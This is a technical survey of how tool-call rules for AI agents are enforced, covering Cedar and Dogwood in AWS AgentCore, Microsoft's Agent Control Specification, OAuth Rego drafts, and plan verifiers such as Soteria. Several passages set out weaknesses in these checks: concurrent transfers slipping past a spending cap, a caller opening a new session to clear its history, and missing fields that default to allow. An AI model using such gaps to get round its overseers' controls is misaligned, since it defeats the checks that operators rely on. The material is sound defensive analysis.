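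Some facts in a request are more trustworthy than others. In one of AWS's examples, a customer gets a bulk discount only with platinum status and an order of at least 50 items. The status comes from a login token that the model can't change, but the model writes the order quantity. Cedar can limit the quantity but can't check that it matches what the customer asked for.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation. Ignoring a `permit` rule is safe because the gateway refuses calls by default, but ignoring a `forbid` rule could let through a call that the rule should have blocked. AgentCore reduces this risk by checking each rule against a list of the available tools and their arguments, which it generates from the tools' descriptions.

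### What a solver can find in Cedar rules

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so the same request always gets the same decision. Cedar's developers can therefore translate a set of rules into a formula about a single request, written in SMT-LIB, the common language of SMT solvers. *How We Built Cedar* describes this encoding as sound, complete and decidable, so a solver's answer about the formula is also correct for the rules.

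AWS gives several examples of mistakes that this analysis finds:

- A rule requires a customer's status to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it can never permit anything. The author meant "or".
- A rule applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items, so it permits every order.
- One rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The first rule has no effect.

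The solver can also compare two versions of the rules. Suppose the old version permits discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products, and the new version applies that exception only to orders above 200 items. The added condition narrows the exception, so it loosens the rule even though it looks like a restriction. The solver searches for a request that the new version permits and the old one refuses, such as a discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items.

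Rego and other policy languages are also in use. *Cedar* (2024) reports that Cedar performs far better than Rego and OpenFGA, and describes the language's design as a balance that allows a complete logical encoding.

### Rules about earlier calls

Under the same design, a Cedar rule can't refer to anything the agent did earlier. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer, then makes up a different account number and transfers money to it, and another that approves an insurance claim and denies it seconds later. Cedar rules would allow both because each call is acceptable by itself. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates written instructions into Cedar, left rules about required sequences of actions to future work.

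AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to cover such rules. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, with the same meaning. Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block that can refer to recorded events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of events. A "request" event records a call the agent makes, a "response" event records that the tool finished successfully, and an "error" event records that the gateway refused the call or the tool failed. Events carry the call's arguments, and response events also carry the tool's output.

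The main example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits an agent to sell shares only if somebody has approved the sale. Its parts work as follows:

| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `permit` with the action `SellShares` | The rule can allow share sales, for any principal and any resource. |
| `when temporal` | The condition is about the history of this session. |
| `formerly within 1h` | A matching event must have occurred in the last hour. |
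| `ApproveSale` with `::response` | The event is a completed call to the approval tool. |
| `eventResource` | The approval went through the same gateway as the sale. |
| `input.stock` and `input.shares` | The approval was for the same stock and the same number of shares. |
| `output.approved: true` | The approval tool returned "yes". |

Without the last line, a rejection would permit the sale, because a call to the approval tool completes successfully even when the approver says no.

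The rule still lets an agent reuse an approval, which the rule's author may not expect. An agent with approval to sell 100 shares can sell 100 shares repeatedly for an hour. AWS documents a separate pattern for single-use approvals, which requires that no sale has completed *since* the last approval.

The email rule also needs "since". In slightly shortened syntax, it could be:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendEmail", resource)
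when temporal {
  !Action::"ApproveEmail"::response{ eventResource: resource,
      input.text: context.input.text, output.approved: true }
  since within 24h
  Action::"ReadPage"::response{ eventResource: resource,
      output.trusted: false }
};
```

This policy forbids an email if the agent has read an untrusted page in the last 24 hours and nobody has approved that exact text since. The tool that reads pages has to report whether a page is trusted, because Dogwood can't determine this. The English rule had no time limit, but AgentCore requires a time window of at most 24 hours.

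### Three transfers at once

Dogwood can also count events and add up their arguments, for example to cap an agent's transfers at $5,000. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* recounts AWS's example of how such a cap can fail. An agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. One version of the rule adds up completed transfers, using response events. The other adds up requests, including the one under evaluation. To be fair to the first version, suppose that it also adds the amount of the current request:

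| Transfer | Completed transfers plus this one | Verdict | All requests so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| 2 | $2,000 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| 3 | $2,000 | allow | $6,000 | refuse |

Both versions can fairly be described as "Transfers must not exceed $5,000," but the first lets $6,000 through because no transfer has finished when the gateway checks the others. The second stops at $4,000. If the agent waited for each transfer to finish, both versions would refuse the third, so a test that runs one call at a time would not reveal the difference.

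Counting requests is the safer choice for a cap, but it also counts transfers that the bank rejects. Two failed transfers of $2,000 would therefore block a third, even though no money had moved.

Neither completion events nor request events work well for single-use approvals. AWS's rule permits a transfer if no transfer has *completed* since the last approval, so two transfers in quick succession could both use the same approval. According to AWS, AgentCore makes only one authorization decision at a time in each session, but a decision can finish long before the transfer does. If the rule matched requests instead, each transfer request would block itself, because it would count as a transfer made since the approval.

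Privy, whose software signs cryptocurrency transactions, has the same problem as Dogwood. It updates its running totals only after signing, and its documentation warns that several simultaneous requests may all pass. The documentation describes the feature as "disaster prevention, not strict real-time enforcement".

### Metric first-order temporal logic

Dogwood's operators are shorthand for formulas in a subset of metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL). "Metric" means that its operators carry time limits, and "first-order" means that formulas can contain variables for data. The share-sale rule looks like this:

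```
always, for every stock s and number n:
  SellShares(s, n)  implies  once[0,1h] ApproveSale(s, n, yes)
```

LTL has no variables, so it would need a separate formula for every combination of stock and number. The basic operator for the past is "p since q", with a time interval that limits how long ago q held. Dogwood's `formerly` operator is "once q", the special case where p is always true. In "p since q", p must still hold at the current event, so a single-use approval rule that matches requests blocks the request it should allow.

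Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, had already studied which MFOTL rules a program can enforce while a system runs. Their enforcer can suppress some events, cause others and only observe the rest. In their example, the enforcer can close doors or keep them closed, and sensors report when somebody knocks. "A door never opens within five seconds of closing" is enforceable, because the enforcer can keep the door closed. "Nobody ever knocks" is a safety property too, but it is not enforceable, because the enforcer can only observe knocks.

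Hublet and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every rule of the form "always φ", whether it is enforceable, even if φ never depends on the future. However, every enforceable rule of that form is equivalent to one in a restricted syntax, which ensures that each violation involves an event the enforcer can suppress or a missing event it can cause. A program can check whether a rule follows this syntax, but someone may have to rewrite the rule by hand first.

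Dogwood's `permit` and `forbid` rules have much the same structure. Each applies to a request the gateway is about to allow or refuse, so the gateway can prevent a violation by refusing the request. But the gateway can't cause events. "Log every access to a medical record within one minute" is a safety property, because a missing entry is a definite violation once the minute has passed. An enforcer in the style of Hublet and colleagues could write the entry itself, but with a Dogwood rule the gateway can only refuse the agent's later calls.

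Their theory also treats every action as instantaneous, so a transfer can't be half finished. Dogwood splits each call into a request and a response, which is more realistic for tools that take minutes to run. But rule writers then have to choose between the request and the response when they write a rule, and the wrong choice caused the problem in the transfer example.

The tool, EnfPoly, adds about 500 lines of code to an existing monitor for the same logic. On random rules and traces of 1,000 time steps, it needed less than 0.1 milliseconds per event on average, and its memory use stayed constant as the trace grew. In most tests it matched or beat GREP, an enforcer for a simpler language, but GREP was up to 20% faster on one of three rules when events were frequent.

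### What it costs to keep a history

AWS warns that Dogwood's evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log. EnfPoly's results suggest that the logic doesn't require this dependence, though EnfPoly's published language has no counts or sums. AgentCore limits time windows to 24 hours, which also limits how far back the gateway has to look.

Storing the history safely is more work. According to InfoQ, anyone running Dogwood must provide trusted timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for tools and fields, durable storage, and strict separation between customers. The logs can also contain sensitive data. AWS released its reference interpreter for experiments rather than production, but has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine and an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood.

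AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's ID, so a caller can get an empty history by starting a new session. This doesn't weaken the share-sale rule, which refuses a sale unless the history contains an approval, but it lets the caller get around the transfer cap and the email rule, which refuse a call *because* of something in the history. AWS says that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. Adding or updating a temporal rule also ends all active sessions that use temporal rules, which resets their counts to zero.

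The service allows 25 temporal rules per policy engine and three temporal operators per rule. A rule can require two approvals but can't require that they come from different people, because the service's `count` operator counts events. According to InfoQ, however, the Dogwood language has an operator for counting distinct values.

Dogwood does not yet support windows tied to the clock, such as "per calendar day", rules for handoffs and locks between several agents, or liveness properties such as "every complaint eventually gets an answer". These features are on the roadmap. Liveness properties will need more than a new operator, because refusing calls cannot make an agent answer a complaint, and Hublet and colleagues proved that every property their enforcer can enforce is a safety property.

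The greatest loss is automated analysis, because Cedar's reasoning tools don't support temporal conditions. AWS gives this as the reason for creating a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Dogwood evaluates the temporal condition first and passes the result to Cedar as one more field of the request, so Cedar makes the decision as before. To analyse the rules in advance, a solver would have to consider every possible history as well as every possible request. Checking one recorded run is much easier. *VIGIL* (2026), another system for enforcing rules on agents, does this by turning each decision into a single SMT query, since a safety property over a finite trace becomes a formula without quantifiers.

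AWS's own tutorial on temporal rules shows why analysis in advance would be useful. It sets out seven controls for a private banking agent, and several of the published rules do something else:

- The rule that should cap total trades at $60,000 adds up the `cost` field of price lookups, not of trades.
- The rule that should block trades after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser is a `permit` with the exception the wrong way round. It permits trades only when the adviser has *not* been in contact.
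- All seven controls use `permit` rules, and one applicable `permit` is enough. The rule about approvals for large trades also permits any trade below $25,000, so a $15,000 trade would go through with no price lookup, no client profile and no regard for the cap.

The last mistake is easy to make because each rule looks like a restriction when read alone. In AWS's reference documentation, the transfer cap is a `forbid`, which avoids this mistake. With ordinary Cedar rules, adding a `permit` can never make the rules more restrictive, so comparing them before and after the change should alert anyone who thought they were adding a limit.

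AWS may recover some of this. In December 2026 it previewed Greenlight, which blocks tool calls that break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight uses automated reasoning to find gaps and conflicts in the rules, including combinations of access that could lead to an unintended action. That would help with the banking rules only if the analysis extends to conditions about history.

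Other groups are designing their own languages for the same kind of rule. *VIGIL* appeared in June 2026, two months before Dogwood, and *Sapien* (2026) followed in October. *Sapien* uses regular expressions over tool calls, with variables to carry data from one call to the next. A policy describes the permitted sequences, and the agent may make a call only if its earlier calls, followed by the new one, form the beginning of a permitted sequence. A Dogwood rule restricts one action and leaves the order of the others open. *Sapien* also allows conditions in plain English, which a language model evaluates during the run. MFOTL has no equivalent, so a translator into Dogwood could preserve the order of the calls but would have to handle those conditions some other way.

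## Agent Control Specification and other portable formats for agent rules

A Cedar or Dogwood rule only takes effect where something evaluates it, and a company's agents may not all run behind the same gateway. Suppose one team builds an agent with LangChain and another uses OpenAI's Agents SDK. Both frameworks supply the loop around the model, but each has its own hooks, where developers can attach code to a step. The rule "no email to outside recipients" becomes a callback handler in LangChain and a guardrail in OpenAI's SDK, and somebody has to keep the two versions consistent. When Microsoft announced its own remedy, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), in June 2026, it complained that a security team has no single place to write or audit its rules.

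### Rules in TOML, JSON, Python and English

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. It found mechanisms that let people write rules for an agent in 13 papers, 14 products and 8 plugins. Two researchers independently coded a random fifth of the papers and products and agreed on a set of categories. One then coded the rest, and the other spot-checked the coding. For each mechanism, they recorded who writes the rules, how narrow the rules are, what enforces them, what notation they use and when they become fixed.

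The figure of 14 products is probably too high. It comes from a table with a separate row for each layer of rules. Claude Code has three rows and Cursor has two, so the 14 rows cover only 11 products.

The notations vary. Gemini CLI reads rules in TOML, OpenClaw reads them in JSON, and Copilot CLI takes them as command-line flags. Claude Code's hooks are in JavaScript, and LangChain's are in Python. Four of the papers each use a different specialised policy language. Plain-English rules, such as those in Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, are the easiest to move, because anybody can paste them into another agent's instructions. But only the model enforces them, so prompt injection can defeat them.

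Wang and colleagues studied the human role in agent security rather than file formats, and they did not test whether a rule from one product would run in another. Their survey therefore shows that rule formats vary, but it does not show what problems this causes.

### Eight places to check a rule

ACS separates the rule from the framework. A configuration file, called a manifest, lists the rules and the points in the agent's loop where they apply. The host, which is the program that runs the agent, calls ACS at those points and carries out the verdict. Microsoft defines eight interception points (the manifest calls them "intervention points"):

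| Interception point | What the host is about to do | What a refusal can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | start the session | the whole session |
| `input` | pass on the user's message | the model reading it |
| `pre_model_call` | send the full context to the model | the model call |
| `post_model_call` | act on the model's reply | any action based on the reply |
| `pre_tool_call` | run a tool | the tool call |
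| `post_tool_call` | show the tool's result to the model | the model reading the result |
| `output` | return the final response | the response leaving the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | close the session | very little; this point is for logging and audit |

A rule about sending email has to run at `pre_tool_call`, because by `post_tool_call` the email has already been sent. A rule that keeps malicious web pages from reaching the model should run at `post_tool_call`.

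At each point ACS builds a standard input for the rule engine. For an email to somebody outside the company, it would look roughly like this:

```
{ "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": { "kind": "tool_args",
                     "value": { "to": "ana@example.org" } },
  "snapshot":    { ...everything the host reports about the session... },
  "annotations": { ...results from classifiers or other checks... },
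  "tool": { "name": "send_email", "clearance": ["internal"] } }
```

The engine's answer becomes one of four verdicts. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed but records a warning, "deny" blocks it, and "escalate" sends it to someone for approval. A rule can also have part of the text redacted.

According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, ACS returns "deny" if an error occurs during evaluation. This is the safer choice, but a rule that relies on a classifier could stop the agent's work whenever the classifier is down. The denial also protects only hosts that call ACS and enforce its verdict.

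### One email rule in Python and Node

ACS has no rule language of its own. It can pass the input to Cedar, a custom engine or Rego, which Microsoft uses in its main example. Rego is the declarative language of Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose rule engine. A Rego rule computes a decision, such as allow or deny, from structured input data.

Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to outside recipients. A shortened manifest for it could read:

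```
policies:
  recipients: { type: rego, bundle: ./policy, query: data.mail.verdict }
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy: { id: recipients }
```

The rule itself is in a separate Rego file, along these lines:

```
package mail
default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}
verdict := {"decision": "deny"} if {
  input.tool.name == "send_email"
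  not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.com")
}
```

Under the Agent Control Specification (ACS), a Python program and a Node program each load the same manifest, submit the same tool call and get "deny". Each framework needs one adapter instead of its own copy of every rule. JANI was designed to avoid the same kind of duplication. The adapters still depend on the hooks each framework provides, so ACS can't apply rules before the model call if the framework has no hook there.

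The Python and Node kits agree, but both load the same compiled core, written in Rust. Their agreement therefore shows that the two wrappers work, but not that two teams working only from the written specification would build evaluators that agree.

The example also gives both programs an identical snapshot, with the recipient under `to`. ACS standardises where the arguments appear in the input, but not what each tool calls them, so another email tool might call this field `recipients`. The rule would then refuse every email, including those to colleagues, because the input would have no `to` field.

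### What the host has to remember

Microsoft's motivating example for ACS is an agent that holds a Slack token. The agent can safely post a meeting summary, but the token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. A rule for this case needs the session's history, which ACS doesn't keep, so the host must include earlier tool calls, approvals and sensitivity labels in every snapshot. ACS can compare data's sensitivity label with a tool's clearance, but the host has to track where the data came from.

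This design makes ACS simple and ensures that the same manifest, snapshot and results from outside checks always produce the same verdict. However, most of the difficulty of the Slack example is now in the host, and ACS does not specify how hosts record history. Suppose a Rego rule denies an email if `input.snapshot.read_untrusted_page` is true, but a second host records the same fact as `tainted`. Rego normally doesn't treat a missing field as an error, so refusal on failure isn't triggered. The condition doesn't hold, so the deny rule doesn't apply and the default "allow" stands.

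A careful author can avoid this by making "deny" the default and allowing the email only if the field is present and false. The second host would then block too many emails, but somebody would soon notice.

### Three other proposals

Agent Policy Specification (APS) is the closest rival to ACS in name and purpose. It is a self-described vendor-neutral standard that puts a checking layer between the agent and its language model. According to *What is APS?*, it will have three interception points, for messages, tool calls and model responses. For each, APS is meant to define the data to be evaluated, how rules are declared and combined, and what the runtime must do with the decision. In May 2026 the core specification was unfinished, a TypeScript implementation was in pre-release, and a Java version and a conformance test suite were only planned.

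A third proposal moves the check to the other end of the call. OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorise one program to act on an account held by another service. Its permissions, called scopes, are fixed lists such as "read orders" and "make purchases". Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization*, argue that such lists suit agents badly, because nobody knows in advance which steps "find and buy a laptop" will take. Under their internet draft, authorisation works like this:

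1. The agent proposes a Rego rule for its own behaviour, along with a plain list of the actions and addresses it wants to use.
2. An authorisation server checks the rule's syntax, rejects dangerous operations such as calls to outside websites, and compares the plain list with what the agent may do. It can also ask the user for consent.
3. The server issues an access token that carries the rule or a reference to it.
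4. The shop evaluates the rule each time the agent makes a request, and refuses requests that break it.

An agent can write its own restrictions, but the authorisation server has to approve them. This safeguard is limited because the server mainly checks the plain list, which the draft calls an approximate upper bound. The draft makes the shop responsible for ensuring that the rule stays within what was approved.

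The draft specifies how to transmit the rule but not what its fields mean. The shop builds the input, whose structure is left to "bilateral agreement" between the agent's developer and the shop. Suppose a rule written for a shop that counts in cents allows purchases when `input.amount <= 50000`, a limit of $500. A shop that counts in dollars would also parse the rule correctly, but would allow purchases up to $50,000.

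*OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a research prototype that checks agent actions, including those that don't look like tool calls. For example, an agent might read a phone number through an API, paste it into a calendar by clicking on the screen, and later email it. The prototype converts each pending action into a common event with nine fields: session, agent, channel, action type, target, payload, provenance, additional context and time. A single enforcement point checks the event just before the action takes effect. The action stays in its original format, so the screen controller and the email tool don't need to adopt a common one.

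Unlike ACS, OpenAgentFlow keeps the session's history. If the enforcement point recorded the phone number when it came out of the contacts app, it can detect the number in an email, even when a different agent sends the email. The agents don't have to report where data came from. But the enforcement point can only detect values that passed through a channel it monitors, and it can't stop actions that bypass it.

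OpenAgentFlow correctly judged 97.62% of 1,220 recorded agent actions from a public benchmark, making 29 errors. It caught 96.59% of the unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones. These figures are for the whole system, including the later stages that judge an action's meaning when the fixed rules can't settle a case. They are not evidence that its event format would work in someone else's enforcement point.

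| Proposal | What it fixes | What it leaves open | Backers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Control Specification | Eight interception points, the rule engine's input, verdicts, refusal on failure | The rule language, session history, names of tool arguments | Microsoft, with statements from 11 partner companies | Public preview |
| Agent Policy Specification | Three interception points, with data, rule interface and required responses | Much of the core text, as of May 2026 | No company named on its introductory page | Design phase |
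| OAuth Rego draft | How a Rego rule travels with an access token, and who checks it | Names, units and meanings of the input fields | Individuals at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta | Version 00, expires on 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAgentFlow | A nine-field event and one check before each action | What actions mean on new channels, and anything that bypasses the check | Researchers at three universities | Research prototype |

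### What MCP standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is also a shared format for agents, but it standardises how they connect to outside services, as Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*. For example, a Slack connector written for MCP works with any agent that supports the protocol. By their account, MCP leaves the agent's identity, permissions and list of allowed tools to other standards.

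AgenticFormat is a proposed portable format in which a YAML or JSON file describes the whole agent. The proposal's example is a code-review agent that connects to GitHub through MCP and may call only two GitHub tools, one to fetch a proposed change and one to post a comment.

MCP makes enforcement easier because calls to different services have a common form, so one proxy can check all the calls that pass through it. Intercept, one of the plugins in the survey by Wang and colleagues, applies YAML rules to MCP calls. But two MCP email connectors can name the recipient field differently, so a rule about recipients may need a separate version for each.

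### What NIST has produced

The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns of a "fragmented ecosystem" if agents can't work reliably with each other and with outside systems. The Initiative has three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the resulting guidelines will be voluntary.

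So far, the Initiative has mainly produced consultations and general guidance. It took over two consultations that were already open. One was a request for information on agent security, which NIST (2026) issued in January. The other was a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), which asks companies what support they see for protocols such as MCP and how existing standards might need to change.

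In May, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these hold back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. In August, NIST used comments on the concept paper to write a blog post about poor identity practices, most of which are decades old. Booth (2026) followed in October with a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

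Some of NIST's work on agents does not carry the Initiative's name. In October, NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and invited comments until 18 December. A shared vocabulary for attacks will help people who write rules. But none of this work provides a common format for the rules, and NIST has not endorsed any of the four proposals.

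### More formats, few implementations

The proposals compete less than their number suggests. ACS checks a call before it leaves the agent's host, while the OAuth draft checks it when it reaches the service, so a company could sensibly use both. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) similarly found "less direct duplication than you might expect" in the work at two large internet standards bodies. But her comparison does not cover ACS and APS, which were developed outside those bodies and overlap a great deal.

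Using the same rule language doesn't make the rules portable either. ACS and the OAuth draft both use Rego, but a spending limit has to look for the amount in different places. AgentCore's Cedar rules use a third:

```
ACS:          input.policy_target.value.amount
OAuth draft:  input.action.amount    (if agent and shop agree on this)
AgentCore:    context.input.amount
```

A translator could easily rename these fields, but it could not determine whether the amount is in cents or whether it includes transfers still in progress.

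The best evidence that a format reduces fragmentation would be a second implementation by people who did not design the format. None of Microsoft's 11 partner statements describes one. Obsidian Security comes closest: it says it enforces ACS rules across third-party applications, but doesn't say whether it built its own evaluator. APS had one unfinished implementation in May. OpenAgentFlow has only its designers' prototype. The OAuth draft has no section on implementations, and no IETF working group had adopted it, although one had adopted a related draft, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026).

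ACS has already begun to split within Microsoft, which copied it into its Agent Governance Toolkit and changed it there. The original attaches redactions to a verdict as "effects", whereas the toolkit's version has a separate "transform" verdict and adds a section for approvals. A rule that redacts text may therefore need different output for each version. Such changes are normal in a preview, but the versions diverged before anyone outside Microsoft had to keep up with them.

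For now, ACS can reduce duplication inside a company that uses several frameworks and is willing to build its rules around Microsoft's code. Across the industry, the four proposals have added more formats than they have replaced. Microsoft already has test cases that compare the verdicts of its .NET and Rust kits. If another team wrote an evaluator from the specification and ran those cases, the disagreements would show how much the specification leaves to interpretation.

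## Verifiers for language-model agents and where their specifications come from

Rules written in the portable formats for agents are checked against one action at a time, and somebody has to write them first. Some research systems verify an agent's whole plan before it runs. These systems are closer to model checking, but they depend just as much on whoever translated the written policy into formulas.

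### Soteria checks the plan, then the run

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built such a system for agents that work through tool calls, such as an airline's customer-service agent. Each tool gets a contract, which consists of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. A payment tool, for example, might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. The company's policy becomes a set of first-order formulas about the trace, which records every call with its arguments and result. One formula allows a cancellation only after a lookup:

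```
for every call c = CancelReservation(x, reason)
there is a call d = GetReservation(y)
such that d comes before c, and y = x
```

The condition y = x requires the agent to look up the same reservation it cancels. Without it, an agent could satisfy the formula by looking up reservation RES456 and then cancelling RES123. The formula puts no condition on what the lookup returned. A stricter airline rule requires that, before a cancellation, a separate tool has returned "true", confirming that the customer has not yet flown any part of the trip.

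The agent writes a plan in a small Python-like language before it calls any tool. The plan is a graph of states. Each transition makes at most one tool call, and conditions on earlier results determine which transition comes next. In He and colleagues' example, the plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours, without checking whether the customer has flown.

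Soteria uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to find the mistake. It translates the plan into Dafny and adds a log for each tool named in a formula, with a counter to record the order of calls. At every end state, Dafny must prove that each entry in the cancellation log has an earlier, matching entry in the flown-check log. On the path that cancels, the flown-check log is empty, so the proof fails. The model gets the error and can revise the plan up to eight times. Dafny also checks that every call meets its tool's precondition and that the plan can't get stuck halfway.

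The proof holds only if the tools behave as the postconditions in their contracts describe. Plans also can't contain cycles, and the model may not follow its plan or may run out of attempts before the plan passes. A monitor therefore checks each call again during the run. It adds the proposed call to the actual trace, evaluates the formulas and blocks the call if any formula would fail. This needs no solver, since the trace is a short list of known values. A blocked agent can go back to the plan to see which steps remain.

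### Zero violations, by construction

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline benchmark, 114 from a retail benchmark, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involves files, documents and terminals. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a formula. The table gives percentage success rates for three of the five methods, in the order no guardrail / AgentSpec / Soteria. AgentSpec is a rule-based monitor that blocks calls but has no plan.

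| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 / 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 19.3 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 0.0 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 / 36.0 / 62.0 | 34.2 / 32.5 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 0.0 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 26.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 29.8 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 2.3 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 / 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 37.7 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 9.3 / 18.6 |

The other two baselines were NeMo Guardrails, which uses a language model to judge each call, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, another runtime monitor. Soteria had the highest success rate in all twelve combinations and never violated a formula.

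The second result is no evidence that the formulas capture the airline's policy. The monitor blocks calls that would violate the formulas, and the evaluation counts violations of the same formulas, so a working monitor should score zero.

The higher success rates are better evidence, because a monitor that only blocked calls would not produce them, but they come from single runs. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, using three planning attempts instead of eight to save money, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. An airline task with that model cost about 12.5 cents with Soteria and 3.1 cents with no guardrail, because the agent makes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria was often cheaper.

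When He and colleagues rewrote their formulas in AgentSpec's rule format, AgentSpec still let through eight violations on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini. The airline rules restrict a call by its arguments or by what came before it, so a monitor with a faithful copy of them could have blocked every violation. Something must have been lost in the rewriting or in the way the monitor was connected. One possible cause is that AgentSpec rules have no direct equivalent of "there is an earlier call".

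### A ban moves easily, a duty doesn't

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a set of predicates and a sequence of enforcement functions. According to *AgentSpec* (2025), a predicate checks the current state and the action, if any, that triggered the rule. A rule about earlier calls therefore works only if the state records them. Enforcement is not limited to blocking, since one function has the model plan a corrective action.

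*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses the type system of an existing programming language, Haskell, instead of a rule language. The agent acts by writing Haskell programs, which run only if they pass the type checker. In one example, every entry in a bibliography file must come from the database DBLP. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type `Trusted Bib`, and the only way to get one is to fetch it from DBLP. If the model makes up an entry, the program fails the type check.

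This approach needs no translator, because the model writes in a language that existing tools already accept. Zhou and colleagues could reuse LIO, an established Haskell library for controlling where information flows, without modifying it. However, the developer's code around the agent has to be in the same language, and most agent frameworks are not written in Haskell.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that cover obligations as well as permissions and prohibitions. An obligation is something the agent must do because the system permitted something else, and a dispensation waives that obligation. The paper's prototype, AgenticRei, evaluates these policies outside the language model.

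Two of their examples show how differently rules travel. The first bans agents from deleting user records. The second requires an agent that installs software to notify the chief information security officer (CISO). In the four systems, the rules could look like this:

| System | "Never delete a user record" | "After installing software, notify the CISO" |
|---|---|---|
| Soteria | No delete call may have a user record as its argument. | Every install call must have a later notify call. |
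| AgentSpec | On a delete call, if the target is a user record, stop. | After an installation, have the model plan the notification. |
| Language-based agent control | Give the agent no function that deletes user records. | Offer only a function that installs and then notifies. |
| AgenticRei | A prohibition | An obligation attached to the permission to install |

The ban means the same in every row, and Joshi and colleagues note that Cedar and Rego can express it too. The meaning of the duty varies between rows. Soteria tries to prove before the run that every path through the plan includes the notification, and checks again when the task ends. AgenticRei lets the installation go ahead, tells the agent about its duty, sets a deadline and alerts somebody if the agent misses it. Soteria's formulas can express the order of events but not how much time passes, so they can't express the deadline.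 Cedar and Rego have no construct for obligations.

The same gap appears in He and colleagues' tests. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. As with Dogwood, refusing calls can't make an agent take a step it has forgotten, but Soteria can add that step to the plan.

A translation can also look right and still change the rule. Soteria has an airline rule that a refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the reservation. Soteria tracks which results contributed to each value, so an agent that looks up a $300 fare, doubles it and refunds $600 satisfies the rule. In Haskell, a programmer would naturally write the rule with a `Trusted Amount` type, modelled on `Trusted Bib`. Both versions are fair readings of "the refund must come from the reservation", but the Haskell version would prevent the overpayment because a program that doubled a `Trusted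 Amount` would fail the type check.

### How often language models translate correctly

All of these systems need somebody to turn English into formulas. For Soteria, a language model drafted the contracts and formulas, and people went through each policy clause by clause. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 formulas in all. He et al. still found missing and wrongly encoded rules while auditing the results.

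*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) calls this step the bottleneck. It reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the behaviour of language-model agents. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from English into PDDL, a planning language, were semantically correct.

Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). The lower is for GPT-4o without further training, and the higher is for Gemma 2 27B, a small open model that Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned on the task. Both are 2024 models. Each model received an English description of a starting situation and a goal, plus the PDDL file defining the available actions, and had to write the problem file. The problems came from three toy domains: stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms, and painting floor tiles.

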